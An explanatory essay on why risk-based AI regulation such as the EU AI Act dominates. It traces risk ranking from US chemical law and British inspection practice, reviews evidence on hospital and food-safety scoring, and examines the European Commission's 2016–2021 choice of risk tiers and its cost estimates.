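# Risk-based AI regulation: why it dominates and what alternatives have been proposed

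## What risk-based AI regulation means and what it is compared with

Risk-based AI regulation sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. Lawmakers ban the uses they judge most dangerous, put heavy duties on the next group and leave most of the rest alone. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which has four tiers of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. Critics have proposed several other ways to regulate AI.

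A retail chain receives 10,000 job applications a year and buys an AI tool from a software company to screen them. The tool scores every application. The chain's recruiters read the 1,000 with the highest scores, and the other 9,000 applicants get an automatic rejection.

Under a risk-based law, officials would ask how badly a wrong score could hurt an applicant, how likely a wrong score is, and what duties the software company and the chain should therefore have. The EU's AI Act settled much of this in advance for whole classes of use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists employment and worker management among the Act's high-risk categories, along with critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Most software falls into much lower risk categories. *Risk levels*, a guidance page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, gives spam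 filters, product suggestions and computer games as examples of uses with few duties or none.

Other kinds of law would treat the same tool differently. A rights-based law would let each rejected applicant demand, for example, an explanation or a fresh decision by a human, however low the assessed risk. A principles-based law would require fairness and openness in general terms and leave the employment regulator or the chain to work out what that means for a scoring tool. A precautionary law would require the software company to show that the tool is safe enough before anyone uses it. A liability law would determine who must compensate an applicant after a wrongful rejection. An entity-based law would focus on whether the company that develops the underlying AI runs its whole business safely, rather than on the tool.

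### Risk, uncertainty and harm

In formal risk analysis, risk is the probability of an event multiplied by the measurable harm it would cause, as the law professor Margot Kaminski explains in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. Suppose that 2 percent of the chain's applicants are good candidates whom the tool wrongly rejects, and that regulators value a lost interview at €500. The expected harm is 0.02 × €500, or €10 per application, which makes €100,000 a year. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance each year of a data leak that would cost applicants €10 million in total, which is again an expected harm of €100,000 a year. By this arithmetic the two faults are equally risky, though few people would treat them alike, and the first figure depends on the regulators' judgement of what an interview is worth.

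The AI Act has no such formula. It defines risk, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows, as a "combination" of probability and severity, which leaves room to treat a rare disaster as worse than a frequent nuisance. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses nearly the same definition in *Risk-based regulation* (2021). Separate OECD guidance for inspectors warns that high risk is very different from a high likelihood of a violation. If the retail chain keeps sloppy records, it will very probably break a rule, but this may do applicants little harm.

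Some other definitions of risk include uncertainty. The literature review *Risk governance and risk based regulation* (2019) lists several definitions, including the standards body ISO's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Legal writers more often separate risk from uncertainty, following the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished them in 1921. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes risks as having statistical probabilities and effects that can be quantified. Under uncertainty, nobody can calculate these, and a third category covers harms that nobody has thought of.

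The hiring example involves both risk and uncertainty. Testers can estimate the tool's error rate from past applications, so wrongful rejection by this one employer is a risk. If most large employers bought the same tool and it rejected the same people everywhere, the consequences would be much closer to uncertainty. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that certain AI technologies mainly involve uncertainty, because neither the probability nor the size of the damage can be calculated. If that is right, measurement alone cannot determine which risk tier such a technology belongs in, and regulators have to use judgement.

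Risk also differs from harm that has already happened. Kaminski's example is a recruiting program that Amazon built in 2014 and trained on résumés from a ten-year period in which most successful applicants were men. In 2015 the team noticed that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon decided not to use it. A biased tool like this can be seen as harming particular people, each of whom might sue for discrimination, or as posing a risk to all applicants through a fault in its training data, which developers can fix beforehand. Kaminski accepts that the risk view can protect more people, but points out that taking it means assuming employers will keep using such tools.

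### Rules before the harm and rules after it

Lawyers call rules that apply before harm occurs *ex ante*, and rules that apply afterwards *ex post*. Kaminski illustrates the difference with a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Afterwards, prosecutors charged the human backup driver, and Uber settled with the victim's family. The causes included Uber's earlier decisions to cut the crew from two people to one and to override the automatic brakes that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later found that its brakes would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 tests. An ex ante rule could have required a second crew member or working automatic brakes.

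Scholars who favour ex ante rules for AI argue that lawsuits are a poor way to deal with the injuries it causes. AI systems are opaque, so an injured person struggles to prove what caused the injury. Programmers often could not have foreseen the result, and expert evidence is expensive. A design rule, by contrast, covers everyone at once. But Kaminski also notes that regulators find it hard to write standards in advance for systems that will fail in ways nobody can predict, and that a design rule does not compensate the people it failed to protect.

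An ex ante law has to specify who must do what. Under the AI Act, the provider is, roughly, whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges. The deployer uses the system in its work. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the retail chain is the deployer. If the chain had built the tool and used it under its own name, it would have been the provider too, because the European Commission text covers supply for one's own use.

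An impact assessment is a written study, done before a system is used, of whom the system may harm and what will be done about it. Ebers considers it broader than a risk assessment because it covers effects on society and the environment as well as on users. Canada's federal government requires one from public bodies that automate their decisions. For a hiring tool, a good assessment would identify problems like one Kaminski cites from 2022 American guidance, in which a chatbot rejects everyone with a gap in employment and so may exclude people with disabilities.

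A conformity assessment resembles an inspection against a checklist. Under the AI Act, it is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Either the provider or an outside body carries it out, depending on the product. A system might meet every requirement and still disadvantage a group that the drafters had not considered.

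### Risk regulation and risk-based regulation

Risk regulation is any law that aims to prevent or reduce possible harm. Its tools, according to Kaminski, include bans and licences, the analysis and reduction of risks, and measures that apply once a product is in use, such as monitoring. Risk-based regulation is a narrower category that scales duties, or the attention of inspectors, to the assessed risk. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, is risk regulation but is not risk-based, because it barred food additives that research had linked to cancer, however small the risk.

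Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as essentially product safety law, with duties that become stricter as risk rises. A regulator can instead scale inspections to risk while every firm has the same duties. Blanc and Faure (2018) give the example of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which plans its visits by estimated risk and so concentrates on the firms where an accident would be more likely or more serious.

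Either way, someone has to make five decisions, which Fry takes from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. Regulators must decide who or what is at risk, how much risk is tolerable, how to assess it, how to sort it into categories, and which institutions and resources to assign to each category. For the hiring tool, the second decision means setting how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, which statistics can inform but not determine.

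Writers often confuse "risk-based regulation" with "risk regulation", and even careful ones sometimes do. Ebers lists four goals that a "risk-based" approach may have: removing all risk, reducing it to an acceptable level, reducing it until the cost becomes unbearable, and balancing it against the cost of regulation. Ebers takes the list from a paper by Cary Coglianese on *risk regulation*, where it fits better, because a regulator who accepts no risk at all would not scale rules to the level of risk. Kaminski reports that some scholars use "risk regulation" only for risk assessment and mitigation, or even only for cost-benefit analysis. They treat precaution as an alternative to risk regulation, while Kaminski's wider definition includes it, so some disputes between the two camps are about vocabulary.

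### UNESCO's nine approaches

The fullest recent list of options is in *Governing AI* (Gutiérrez, 2026), a guide for legislators published by UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. The guide sorts AI laws and bills into nine approaches, starting with the lightest.

| Approach | What lawmakers do | An example from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Principles-based | State broad aims, which on their own carry no penalty | Peru's AI law of 2023 |
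| Standards-based | Let technical standards fill in the detail of legal duties | EU AI Act: products that follow harmonised standards enjoy a presumption of compliance |
| Agile and experimentalist | Let firms test products under supervision and looser rules | Regulatory "sandboxes" in the EU and South Korea |
| Facilitating and enabling | Support research, skills and infrastructure | Japan's AI law of 2025 |
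| Access to information and transparency | Require disclosure about AI systems | France's rule, from 2016, that public bodies publish how their main algorithms work |
| Adapting existing laws | Amend criminal, privacy or sector law | Colombia's heavier penalty for impersonation with AI |
| Risk-based | Scale duties to the assessed risk | EU AI Act; South Korea's rules on "high-impact" AI |
| Mandatory rights-based | Create enforceable rights | Kenya's right, from 2019, not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions |
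| Liability | Attach sanctions to bad conduct | EU AI Act fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |

Gutiérrez says that the nine approaches are not mutually exclusive and that laws often combine two or more. The AI Act illustrates five of them: standards, sandboxes, transparency, risk and liability. South Korea's law appears under four. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, serves both as an existing law that legislators adapted to automated decisions and as a model of rights-based regulation. Gutiérrez classifies a Brazilian bill as rights-based, while Ebers describes it as both rights-based and risk-based. Adopting risk tiers therefore does not mean rejecting rights or liability, and most laws differ in how much weight they give each approach.

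The list does not cover the whole debate, since it has no heading for precaution or entity-based regulation. Gutiérrez places the AI Act's outright bans under risk, but in Kaminski's scheme they are a precautionary tool. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* likewise finds that the Act's ex ante controls combine precaution with proportionality. In the guide, "liability" includes fines and criminal penalties, whereas in most arguments about AI it means that an injured person can claim compensation. Gutiérrez also covers only national and supranational legislatures, which leaves out the American states.

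### What "dominate" can mean

Ebers calls the risk-based approach the dominant strategy for regulating AI worldwide. Ebers favors the approach, and an industry association, CCIA Europe, supported the research, but the claim is common. Kaminski, who is far more critical of the approach, described a similar convergence in 2023. How strong the convergence is depends on what one measures.

The claim that risk-based regulation dominates is best supported as a description of policy language. Besides the AI Act, Ebers cites the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, a voluntary code from the G7 group of rich democracies, a Council of Europe treaty, Canadian and Brazilian bills, an American executive order and several technical standards. All of these refer to risk, but few bind companies, and the Canadian bill and the American order have since lapsed.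 Kaminski's sample also included little binding law. Of its five texts, only the GDPR was binding at the time, while three were drafts and one was voluntary guidance.

Dominance can also mean that one template influences the others. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* predicts that the AI Act's method will spread through the "Brussels Effect", in which other jurisdictions model their laws on EU legislation. Ebers expects no such effect from the Act but still holds that risk-based regulation dominates. His two claims are compatible because countries can share a vocabulary of risk without adopting the EU's tiers.

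The number of risk-based AI laws in force would be the simplest measure of the approach's dominance, but any count depends on which laws qualify as risk-based. Ebers acknowledges that governments differ widely over what a risk-based approach is, and Fry finds no agreed set of practices behind the label. Peru's 2023 law, for example, lists "risk-based security standards" among its principles, but Gutiérrez classifies it as principles-based.

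## How regulators came to rank by risk before AI

The vocabulary of risk in AI laws predates those laws by several decades. It comes from American officials who had to decide which chemicals were dangerous enough to restrict, and from British inspectors who had more premises to inspect than they could visit.

### From zero tolerance to unreasonable risk

The Delaney Clause, the 1958 ban on food additives linked to cancer, did not let regulators rank those additives by risk. Since that year, American companies have had to show that a new additive is safe before they sell it, and under the clause one sound study that found cancer in rats was enough to rule it out. Officials needed very few numbers because they did not have to estimate how many people would fall ill or how useful the additive was.

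Over time the clause came to cover more substances, because laboratories tested more of them and chemists learned to detect smaller traces. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused tumours in rats, but Congress kept it on sale. In the 1980s the agency tried to approve a cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, whose lifetime cancer risk it estimated at no more than 1 in 19 billion. If every American then alive had faced that risk, the chance of a single extra case would have been about 1 in 80. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the law's matching clause for colourings allowed no exception for trivial risks.

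The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers industrial chemicals, instead put the burden of proof on the government. To restrict a chemical, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, and then choose the least burdensome measure that would deal with the risk. The agency also needed far more numbers, because it had to compare the harm with the cost of preventing it before it could call a risk unreasonable. Some 60,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market unless the agency could make that case.

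Courts pushed other agencies in the same direction. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit for benzene because officials had not shown that the existing limit left a significant risk. The leading opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was plainly insignificant and that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

The new burden proved heavy in the case of asbestos. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail, as the law's "least burdensome" test required. The judges also objected to spending $200 million to $300 million on bans that would save about seven lives. Unlike the 1958 rule, which could ban a dye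 that would probably never hurt anyone, the 1976 rule could leave a substance known to kill people on sale because the agency had not justified the ban well enough. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test only in 2016.

### Four models of risk regulation

According to Kaminski, this quantitative method rose in American law from the 1960s to the 1980s and is the first of four models that drafters of AI laws have borrowed from. An agency defines risk in numbers and usually weighs costs against benefits. It has to justify its figures in court, as the asbestos case shows. A harm nobody can measure is therefore hard to regulate.

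The second model relies on public disclosure. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, an American agency that plans a major project such as a motorway must first publish an environmental impact statement. The agency answers to the public, which can read the statement and object. Critics complain that the law requires little more than disclosure, since an agency may go ahead with a harmful project once it has properly described the damage. The law also requires no continuous monitoring after the project starts.

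In the third model, used in Britain, a central regulator sends inspectors where it judges the risks to be highest. Firms answer to the regulator, which answers to politicians for its choices.

The fourth is enterprise risk management, in which a company continuously looks for and deals with its own risks. Staff answer to their managers, so the process depends heavily on whether employees feel able to challenge decisions. Regulators can encourage it with guidance, the threat of enforcement, or a promise of lighter treatment for firms that follow good practice, but the public may never see the results.

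These models can conflict. A company that must publish every problem it finds has a reason to look less hard, and public consultation is too slow and expensive to run throughout a product's life. Kaminski points out that impact assessments can be based on the second, third or fourth model, so one person who wants an "impact assessment" for AI may mean a public document while another means an internal file.

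Kaminski calls the draft of the EU's AI Act a clear descendant of the British model. The two are similar, but the British method scores individual firms and changes the score as they improve or get worse, while the AI Act mostly classifies types of use.

### How the British method works

In 2004 Britain's finance minister asked Philip Hampton, a businessman, how to reduce the burden of inspections on business without lowering standards. Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, counted 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than 3 million inspections a year. Businesses complained of repeated visits and overlapping forms. Many inspections were also poorly targeted. In 2002–03, local trading standards officers made over 72,000 inspections of low-risk premises but did not visit 40 percent of high-risk premises. National auditors found that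 a pet cemetery licensed as a waste site received eight inspections a year.

Hampton recommended that all regulators base their inspections on risk assessment and inspect only when they have a reason. The Environment Agency had already cut its visits to waste sites from 125,000 a year to 84,000 by assessing the sites' risks. Hampton estimated that the same approach elsewhere could cut inspections by up to a third, or about a million a year. These figures don't measure the effect on pollution or accidents. Hampton expected results to hold up or improve, because regulators would use the freed staff time to advise businesses, and persistent offenders would face tougher penalties. Fines at the time could be smaller than the gain from an offence, as when a man who had been paid £60,000 to dump toxic waste was fined £30,000.

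British regulators were ranking by risk before Hampton's report, to which Kaminski traces the British model. Fry finds the practice already popular in the 1990s, when policymakers believed that over-regulation was holding industry back. Hampton found that 36 of the 63 national regulators used some form of risk assessment. Borraz, Beaussier and colleagues (2022), in *Why regulators assess risk differently*, report that local food inspectors in England developed a scoring system in the 1990s partly to protect their judgement from complaints by businesses and meddling by elected politicians. Hampton's report gave the practice official backing, and by 2007 the government had turned the recommendation into a legal duty.

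In *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, Black and Baldwin (2010) start from the fact that regulators cannot enforce every rule in every firm all the time. The five decisions they describe, from who or what is at risk to where resources go, recur in the systems regulators have built in response. The English food hygiene score illustrates all five.

The regulator first sets its objectives, which here means food that does not make people ill. It starts with dangers rather than rules. The two can differ, as when an inspector finds a broken rule that affects nobody's safety or a danger that no rule covers. The regulator then decides how much risk to tolerate, though Black and Baldwin observe that politics often settles this, whatever the regulator would prefer.

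The third step is to assess the hazard and the likelihood of harm. Some of the danger comes from the business itself, as in a factory that processes raw meat, and some depends on how well the managers control it. The fourth step is to turn these judgements into a score. English food businesses can receive up to 117 points for hazard and up to 55 for poor compliance and weak management. A spotless hospital kitchen might get 30 points for its type of food, 10 for the number of people it serves, 22 because they are frail, and none for faults. Its total of 62 would rank it as riskier than a careless café with 30 points for food, 5 for customers and 20 for its failings. An official at the Food Standards Agency complained to Borraz and colleagues that a hospital kitchen could never leave the top risk category, however well its managers ran it.

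Finally, the regulator allocates its resources according to the scores. English food businesses with the highest totals get two inspections a year, and those with the lowest get one every three years.

Targeting the firm with the highest risk score does not always reduce risk the most. Black and Baldwin imagine two companies, Millco and Scatterco, which pose 80 and 90 units of risk. Millco has one site and cooperative managers, so £5,000 of enforcement would reduce its risk to 20 units. Scatterco is disorganised and spread over many sites, so the same £5,000 would only reduce its risk to 70. A regulator that chose Scatterco for its higher score would remove 20 units of risk, when it could have removed 60 at Millco. Black and Baldwin therefore want regulators to judge separately how readily a firm will respond, as part of a wider reform they call "really responsive" regulation.

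### How well scoring has worked

A firm with a low risk score gets few visits, so a mistake in the score can go unnoticed for years. The best-known case is Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank that depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets. Its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), was one of the regulators whose risk framework Hampton had praised. In early 2006 an FSA panel put the bank under the lightest form of supervision and lengthened the gap between full reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. In September 2007 the Bank of England had to rescue Northern Rock with emergency lending. Depositors queued to take their money out, and the government nationalised the bank early the next year.

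The FSA then had its own auditors examine what its supervisors had done. Moore (2008) reported in *The blame game* that the FSA had held only eight supervisory meetings with the bank between January 2005 and August 2007, and had set no programme for reducing the bank's risks. The FSA had not required its supervisors to analyse the bank's finances, and nobody kept a record of some key meetings.

A low risk score is meant to reduce the time and resources that supervisors give a firm. Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock* quotes a parliamentary committee that blamed the FSA for giving the bank too little of both. Much of what went wrong also looks like bad supervision that could have happened under any system, and the auditors concluded that Northern Rock was an extreme case. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) quotes the FSA's chief executive,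 Hector Sants, who accepted that the supervision had been unacceptable and said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome.

Black and Baldwin see causes beyond this one bank. Supervisors assessed firms one by one and missed the danger building up across the financial system. They also worked under a government that praised "light touch" regulation, and the heads of the FSA and the Bank of England later told Parliament how much hostility they would have met if they had tried to rein in the banks during the boom. When some regulators checked their old assessments against later events, they also found that their supervisors had overrated firms' internal controls by about 30 percent.

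After the crisis, the FSA promised to concentrate on high-impact firms "regardless of probability of failure", which puzzled the finance professor Varma. Risk is usually defined by both probability and impact, and this approach drops probability for the largest firms. That is reasonable if a regulator no longer trusts its own estimates of which large banks are likely to fail.

Hospitals provide a much better test of a scoring system than banks do, because inspectors visit and grade many hospitals, whereas bank failures are too rare for a proper test. UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals* recounts that hundreds of patients died needlessly at the Mid-Staffordshire hospital trust between 2005 and 2009, and that a public inquiry called for closer monitoring of risk. In 2013 the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, introduced Intelligent Monitoring, a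 tool that used about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and reports from whistle-blowers. A trust received 0 points on an indicator for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk. Its score was its total points as a percentage of the highest possible total. A trust with 20 points out of a possible 300 scored 6.7 percent, which put it in the second-highest of six risk bands.

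Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared these scores with what inspectors later found. They took all 103 inspections of hospital trusts that the commission had completed and published in the scheme's first two years, and matched each with the trust's most recent score before the inspection. Large teams of specialists carried out the inspections, each of which ended in a rating of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate.

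| Risk band before the inspection | Rated good or outstanding | Rated requires improvement or inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1–3) | 11 | 39 |
| Low risk (bands 4–6) | 10 | 43 |

The scores classified 49 of the 103 cases correctly, or 47.6 percent. Because four in five inspections ended in a poor rating, even a perfect tool limited to flagging 50 cases would have classified only 69 percent of the 103 correctly. Flagging 50 at random would have classified about 49 percent correctly, so the tool did no better than chance. Inspectors gave poor ratings to 78 percent of the high-risk group and 81 percent of the low-risk group.

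The scores did slightly better at finding the worst trusts. Of 27 cases in the top band, 6 were inadequate, or 22 percent, against 9 percent of the rest. This difference could be luck, and 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts were outside the top band. The commission may also have used other information to decide whom to visit early, which could have made the tool look better or worse than it was. Griffiths and colleagues cannot tell whether the fault lay in the indicators, in the way the tool combined them, or in the inspectors' ratings.

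A second team tried to make the indicators more predictive by using a statistical model to set their weights. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, had data on all 156 acute trusts and could use 57 indicators for 120 of them. They fitted the model to the trusts that inspectors had visited first and used it to predict the ratings of the others. It was right about every trust in the first group and about 24 percent of the second, one percentage point better than chance. A model with nearly as many indicators as trusts will fit almost any data, so it was unlikely to predict well, but machine-learning methods did no better. The one encouraging result was that most trusts with good ratings were inspected late in the cycle. This suggests that the commission, which was by then replacing the tool, had some success in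 visiting weaker hospitals first.

The problem may be these indicators rather than scoring in general. LSE's *Predicting inspection outcomes* reports that combined patient feedback could identify poor care. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that the commission should inspect every trust in turn or choose trusts at random until a working tool existed.

### One European rule, four rankings

Unlike the hospital regulator, food inspectors in Europe have no single definition of risk, although EU law has required them since 2004 to inspect "on a risk basis". The rule, which the EU adopted after the mad cow disease crisis, lists factors to consider, including the hazard of the product and the firm's record, but lets each country decide how to combine them. Borraz and colleagues studied the scoring methods of England, Germany, France and the Netherlands, using official documents, a survey and 50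 interviews with inspectors, policymakers and food professionals.

| Country | How the score works | Who attracts the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| England | Adds up to 117 points for hazard and up to 55 for compliance and management | A broad range of firms |
| Germany | Adds up to 120 points for hazard and up to 80 for likely violations | A broad range, with small firms often scoring as riskier |
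| France | Multiplies hazard, production volume, sensitivity of customers and past record | Large firms |
| Netherlands (from 2007, later dropped) | Used the firm's compliance record alone | Firms with past violations, mostly outside private quality schemes |

Suppose two firms produce equally hazardous food. The first is large, serves vulnerable people and has a perfect record. The second is small, serves ordinary customers and has the worst possible record. In France the first scores 40 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 320 and the second 40 × 1 × 1 × 4 = 160, so inspectors go to the first. In England the first firm's customers add at most 37 points to its score, while the second firm's failings add 55, so the second ranks higher. The original Dutch system, which did not take account of what firms produced, would also have ranked the second higher.

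Borraz and colleagues trace the differences to law and to how business is organised. French inspectors feared that judging a manager's attitude would look like unequal treatment, which the constitution forbids, so they relied on things they could measure. German businesses can challenge an inspection in court as arbitrary, and a long written list of criteria helps the inspector defend it. The Dutch government trusted industry to run its own quality schemes. Inspectors in all four countries said the new rule had mostly formalised what they already did.

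The study compares scoring methods, not rates of food poisoning, so it cannot show which country's method works best. But it weakens a common argument for risk-based regulation, that everyone who follows the evidence will set similar priorities. EU auditors accepted most of the differences, reasoning that each country knows its own risks best.

### The case for scoring anyway

Supporters of scoring can accept most of this evidence and still defend the practice, because a regulator that cannot visit everyone will always neglect someone. Black and Baldwin argue that regulators made such choices long before they had scores, and that a risk framework makes the choices explicit and gives people a way to analyse them. A French inspector told Borraz and colleagues that local managers used to decide alone where to send inspectors, and that the choice was partly random.

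The Dutch experience supports this defence up to a point. The Dutch food authority lost staff, carried out about a quarter fewer inspections in 2017 than in 2010, and no longer had recent information on many firms. By 2020 more than half of them had no current rating. The authority stopped scoring individual firms and began looking for weak points in whole food chains. Within those chains, inspectors choose which firms to inspect, a method one of them described as "gut feeling". Their judgement may be no worse than a bad score, but nobody can test it the way Griffiths and colleagues tested the hospital scores.

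An explicit ranking can still be wrong. Black and Baldwin warn that a number can hide the doubts of the official who chose it, and that regulators often describe uncertainty as risk. Openness is also dangerous for the regulator. The public expects protection everywhere, so a regulator that has put in writing which firms it will mostly leave alone will have to justify that decision when one of them fails.

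## Why the European Union chose risk tiers for AI, 2016 to 2021

The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, had to decide whether AI needed its own law before it could decide how to rank AI systems. In 2016 the EU had adopted the GDPR, which combines individual rights with some duties that depend on risk. The Commission began with voluntary guidelines for AI, but officials later concluded that existing law regulated the organisations that use AI more strictly than the companies that develop it.

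### From guidelines to a draft law

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts, who wrote voluntary ethics guidelines for "trustworthy" AI. The guidelines contained seven requirements, and more than 350 organisations tried out a checklist based on them. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), an official study of the proposed law's likely effects, explains that this was not enough because people harmed by an AI system could not enforce ethical principles, and no outside body had the power to check whether companies followed them. The European Parliament and national leaders were also asking for legislation.

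In October 2019, the Data Ethics Commission, a German government panel, recommended a five-tier "criticality pyramid" for deciding which algorithmic systems needed rules, according to Clifford Chance's *Report by the German Data Ethics Commission on data handling* (2019). Most systems would need no regulation, while those with an unacceptable potential for harm would be banned, according to slides from IRDT (2021), a law and technology institute in Trier. In *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), the German consumer federation vzbv urged EU legislators to act on the report. Meyer (2019), in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*, expected it to influence regulation around the world.

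The Commission's own first plan, a White Paper of February 2020, was simpler and proposed binding rules only for "high-risk" AI. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a system would count as high-risk if it was used in a high-risk sector, such as health care or transport, and its use was likely to cause significant risks. Software that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first condition but probably not the second. Facial recognition and a few other uses could count as high-risk in any sector.

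Critics disliked the single dividing line. Michael Kratsios, the American government's chief technology officer, said that the plan "clumsily attempts to bucket" technologies and that a spectrum would be better, according to Mondaq. The German think tank cep warned in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence* that if the definition of high risk was vague, companies would play down the risks of their products to escape the rules.

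The Commission then dropped the sector test and decided to list specific uses instead. Officials had noticed that some uses in sensitive sectors are low-risk, such as managing documents in a court, and that dangerous uses can turn up in sectors that look safe. They started with 132 examples from a draft report by ISO, the standards body, and added suggestions from Parliament and the public. They screened these against ten criteria, including how severe the harm would be, how many people it could affect, whether those people could opt out, and whether anyone could reverse the result. Recruitment was one of the uses they selected, so the retail chain's hiring tool would be high-risk even though retail is not a high-risk sector.

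Officials also considered letting each provider judge its own system against general criteria. They accepted that this might catch dangerous uses missing from their list, but rejected it because companies would face more cost and uncertainty in working out whether the law applied to them. Instead, the Commission would be able to amend the list later.

The Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI, which would have supported the list, was "scarce" because nobody monitored the technology systematically. In 2021 nobody could test the Commission's ranking the way Griffiths and colleagues tested the English hospital scores, by comparing them with inspectors' later ratings.

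The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. It would ban a few practices, such as public authorities scoring citizens' general trustworthiness, and impose a full set of duties on high-risk systems. Chatbots and deepfakes would require disclosure, and other systems would have no new duties. The proposal was closer to the German pyramid than the White Paper had been, although the resemblance alone does not prove the Commission copied it.

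### Five options and their costs

The European Commission compared five options with doing nothing. Its estimates are for 2025 and assume that companies would pay for every measure they did not already take.

| Option | Systems with binding duties | Maximum cost of compliance | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Only those whose providers join | €0 to €3 billion | €0 |
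| 2. Separate laws for particular uses | Those uses only | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. One law for high-risk AI | About 5–15 percent | €100–500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+. Option 3 plus voluntary codes of conduct | About 5–15 percent | €100–500 million, or up to €3 billion if all other providers volunteered | Slightly over €100 million |
| 4. The same duties for all AI | All | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion |

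Officials first estimated that the new duties would cost €10,780 for a single AI system, made up of €2,763 for data quality, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for information to users. They expected companies to do about a third of this work anyway, which left an added cost of €6,000 to €7,000. That is about 4 percent of the €170,000 they assumed an average system costs to develop, though they reported it as 4 to 5 percent.

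They then applied this percentage to €65 billion, the highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025. This gave about €3 billion, the compliance cost of option 4. Five to 15 percent of €3 billion is €150–450 million, which officials widened to €100–500 million for option 3. The totals leave out the cost of human oversight, which they estimated at €7,764 per system and which the deployer pays. In the hiring example, the retail chain would have to pay recruiters to check the tool's decisions.

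The voluntary label failed because the providers of the riskiest systems could decline to join. Separate laws were a stronger option. The EU already had some, such as its rules on drones and trading algorithms, and officials thought tailored duties would probably protect people better in the cases they covered. But each law would arrive only after a problem had become obvious. Different laws might also define AI differently, and uses that no law mentioned would not be covered.

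Option 4 scored highest for protecting people and for enforcement, but it did worse on cost and proportionality because officials expected most of the extra spending to go on systems that posed little danger. They chose option 3+, whose codes of conduct were meant partly for systems just below the high-risk line. They conceded that risk runs continuously from zero to extremely high, rather than being either high or low.

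Option 4 was a weak alternative to compare with risk tiers, since it would have imposed the full high-risk duties even on spam filters and computer games. The comparison is good evidence that tiers are cheaper than uniform heavy duties. However, the Commission did not estimate the cost of a law that gave everyone affected by AI the same enforceable rights, whatever the risk, and it left compensation to separate liability rules that it planned to propose later.

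### The 5 to 15 percent estimate

The low cost of option 3 depends on the share of systems that would be high-risk, which nobody had measured. Legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, so officials reasoned that these would be exceptional and make up no more than 5 to 15 percent of the total. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, quotes the outside study that supplied the cost figures. Its researchers assumed that high-risk systems account for 10 percent of AI investment, and said that the actual share was unknown. If it were 30 percent, compliance costs would be about €900 million by the same calculation.

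The Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, published a much larger estimate in *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021). It put the total cost at more than €30 billion by 2025, or 17 percent on top of all AI spending. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank whose researchers had worked on the cost study, replied that the Center had misused their numbers.

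Human oversight and a further €10,733 for accuracy and robustness raise the cost per system from €10,780 to €29,277. Dividing that by €170,000 gives the 17 percent figure. This is the cost for a company that does none of the work already. CEPS objected that the Center had ignored normal business practice and applied the cost to all AI, although the main duties would cover only high-risk systems.

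The Center had a better argument about quality management, the internal procedures a provider needs to show that it develops its products properly. Its analyst Ben Mueller included the cost of these procedures, which can reach hundreds of thousands of euros, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Commission staff left it out because they believed most AI companies already had such procedures. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) confirms that the Commission excluded some costs that its own supporting study had counted.

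The omission could be serious for a new company, because setting up quality management from scratch could cost more than the €174,000 of value that the average small or medium-sized business in the EU added in a year. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* adds that the EU study covered only compliance costs, so it left out effects on prices, competition and consumers' trust.

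These criticisms barely change the ranking of the options. A higher cost per system would have made option 4 even more expensive, and a much larger share of high-risk systems would have brought the cost of option 3 closer to that of option 4.

### Whether the case for early rules supports tiers

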